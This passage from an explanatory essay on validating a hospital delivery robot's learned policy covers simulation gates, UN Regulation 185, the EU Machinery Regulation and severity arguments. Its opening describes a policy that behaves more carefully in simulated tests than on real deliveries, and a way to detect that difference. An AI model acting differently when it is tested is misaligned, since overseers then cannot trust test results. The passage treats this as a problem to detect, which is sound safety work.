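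A policy can also behave differently under test without any preference for passing. Suppose a restart in the hospital usually follows an emergency stop, and the policy has learned from the logs to drive carefully after a restart. If every simulated trial starts with the robot standing still, the policy would drive more carefully in the trials than on an ordinary delivery.

The supplier can check for such differences during silent running, when the candidate sees real images, which contain no signs of a simulated test. The supplier recreates those moments in the simulator and compares the candidate's decisions there with its decisions on the real images. If the candidate would open its compartment for a visitor without a badge in some real requests but in none of the simulated copies, the gate's results for that scenario are unreliable, whatever the cause.

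### What regulators ask for

Regulators of self-driving cars have concluded that simulation has to be one kind of evidence among several. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 lets authorities approve cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. A separate Global Technical Regulation has similar content and is for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN's approval system and would have to write the rules into their own law. Member countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation before it takes effect, so No. 185 can't apply before late December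 2026.

The rules require a manufacturer to provide several kinds of evidence:

- An audited safety management system has to cover the whole life of the driving system, including later changes to it. This addresses the risk that the company changes something without testing it.
- Validation has to combine virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Track and road tests help to show how large the gap is between simulation and reality.
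- The simulator itself has to meet credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) explains, so a manufacturer can't submit simulated results without evidence that the simulator is accurate enough.
- After release, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring the vehicles and report on their performance. This is the main way to learn about situations that nobody tested.

A "safety case" connects all this evidence. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities that doubt a claim may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case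 and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

An adoption gate is a strict pass/fail test, so under these rules it could be part of a safety case but not a substitute for one. The rules are more flexible than a gate, but "unreasonable risk" isn't a number, so much depends on how hard an authority questions the manufacturer's arguments. A gate with a fixed limit leaves less room for persuasion. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they should not count as definitive validation of the technology, and that the true test would come from experience on the road.

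None of this applies to the hospital's robot, which isn't a road vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) mentions delivery robots only as a use that might need its own vehicle category in future. The supplier could still write a safety case voluntarily, and the six assumptions in the table would be a reasonable outline for it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) is more likely to cover the robot, and it deals directly with machines whose behaviour changes after sale. It is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" develops. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and area of movement, and must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each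 upload.

An independent body has to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. If the robot relies on the learned policy to stop for people, this rule could apply to the policy. If a conventional scanner cuts the power to the wheels whenever someone is too close, the policy probably isn't a safety component. The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term includes a policy that the supplier retrains every month but freezes in between.

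The regulation also covers "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Monthly retraining that the supplier planned from the start probably doesn't count, so the original risk assessment has to cover it. If the hospital's own engineers retrained the robot to tow heavy laundry trolleys, and it then needed new safety devices, the hospital could legally become the manufacturer.

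This resembles the FDA's scheme for medical devices, which also treats an update differently depending on whether the manufacturer planned for it. But planning to retrain every month doesn't make the results predictable. Waymo presumably planned its August release, and nobody there intended to change how the cars behaved at school buses.

### When a gate might be enough

Relying on a well-validated gate is easiest to justify where violations do little harm. Suppose another hospital robot carries only meals. It weighs 20 kg, moves at half a metre per second and has a padded bumper with a switch that cuts the motors on contact. Its kinetic energy is 2.5 joules. Even if a patient absorbed all of it over 100 cm² of contact, that would be 0.025 joules per square centimetre, about a seventh of the limit that ISO's draft sets for the mildest group of impacts. The robot's usual violation is delivering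 a meal to the wrong bay, which a nurse can correct in a minute.

The hospital might tolerate that in 2% of deliveries. The combined limit of about 1% is well below this, and the total would be 1.8% even if every delivery in an uncovered situation went wrong. The supplier can also measure the gap directly, because real trials endanger nobody. Without any simulation, 149 real deliveries with no violation would show with 95% confidence that the real rate is below 2%. The gate would then mainly catch large losses of skill in each month's retraining, and a few days of service would reveal many of the faults it missed. Demanding more evidence would also delay updates that fix known faults.

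Sceptics can reply that severity depends on the situation as well as on the robot's job. A meal delivered to the wrong bay is usually a nuisance, but it is dangerous if it contains nuts and reaches a patient with a nut allergy. A slow, light robot can still block a fire door. Waymo's recall report lists no collisions with children, but passing a school bus is more serious if a child steps out. The people who classify a use as low-severity are often the same people who chose the scenarios, so if they never thought of allergies, the hazard is missing from both the batch and the severity estimate. The formula doesn't help, because it counts all violations in uncovered situations equally, however serious they are.

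The sceptics are right that nobody can infer low severity from the robot's task alone. But much of the meal robot's safety comes from its weight, speed and bumper switch, which limit the harm from a collision whatever the policy does, and retraining doesn't change them. The hospital can add similar limits for other hazards, for instance by having a nurse check the name on each tray and by using separate software to mark the area around fire doors as closed to the robot. A gate is probably adequate for the violations that remain. The original delivery robot weighs more, moves faster and carries controlled painkillers, so the hospital would need stronger independent limits to rely on the gate in the same way.
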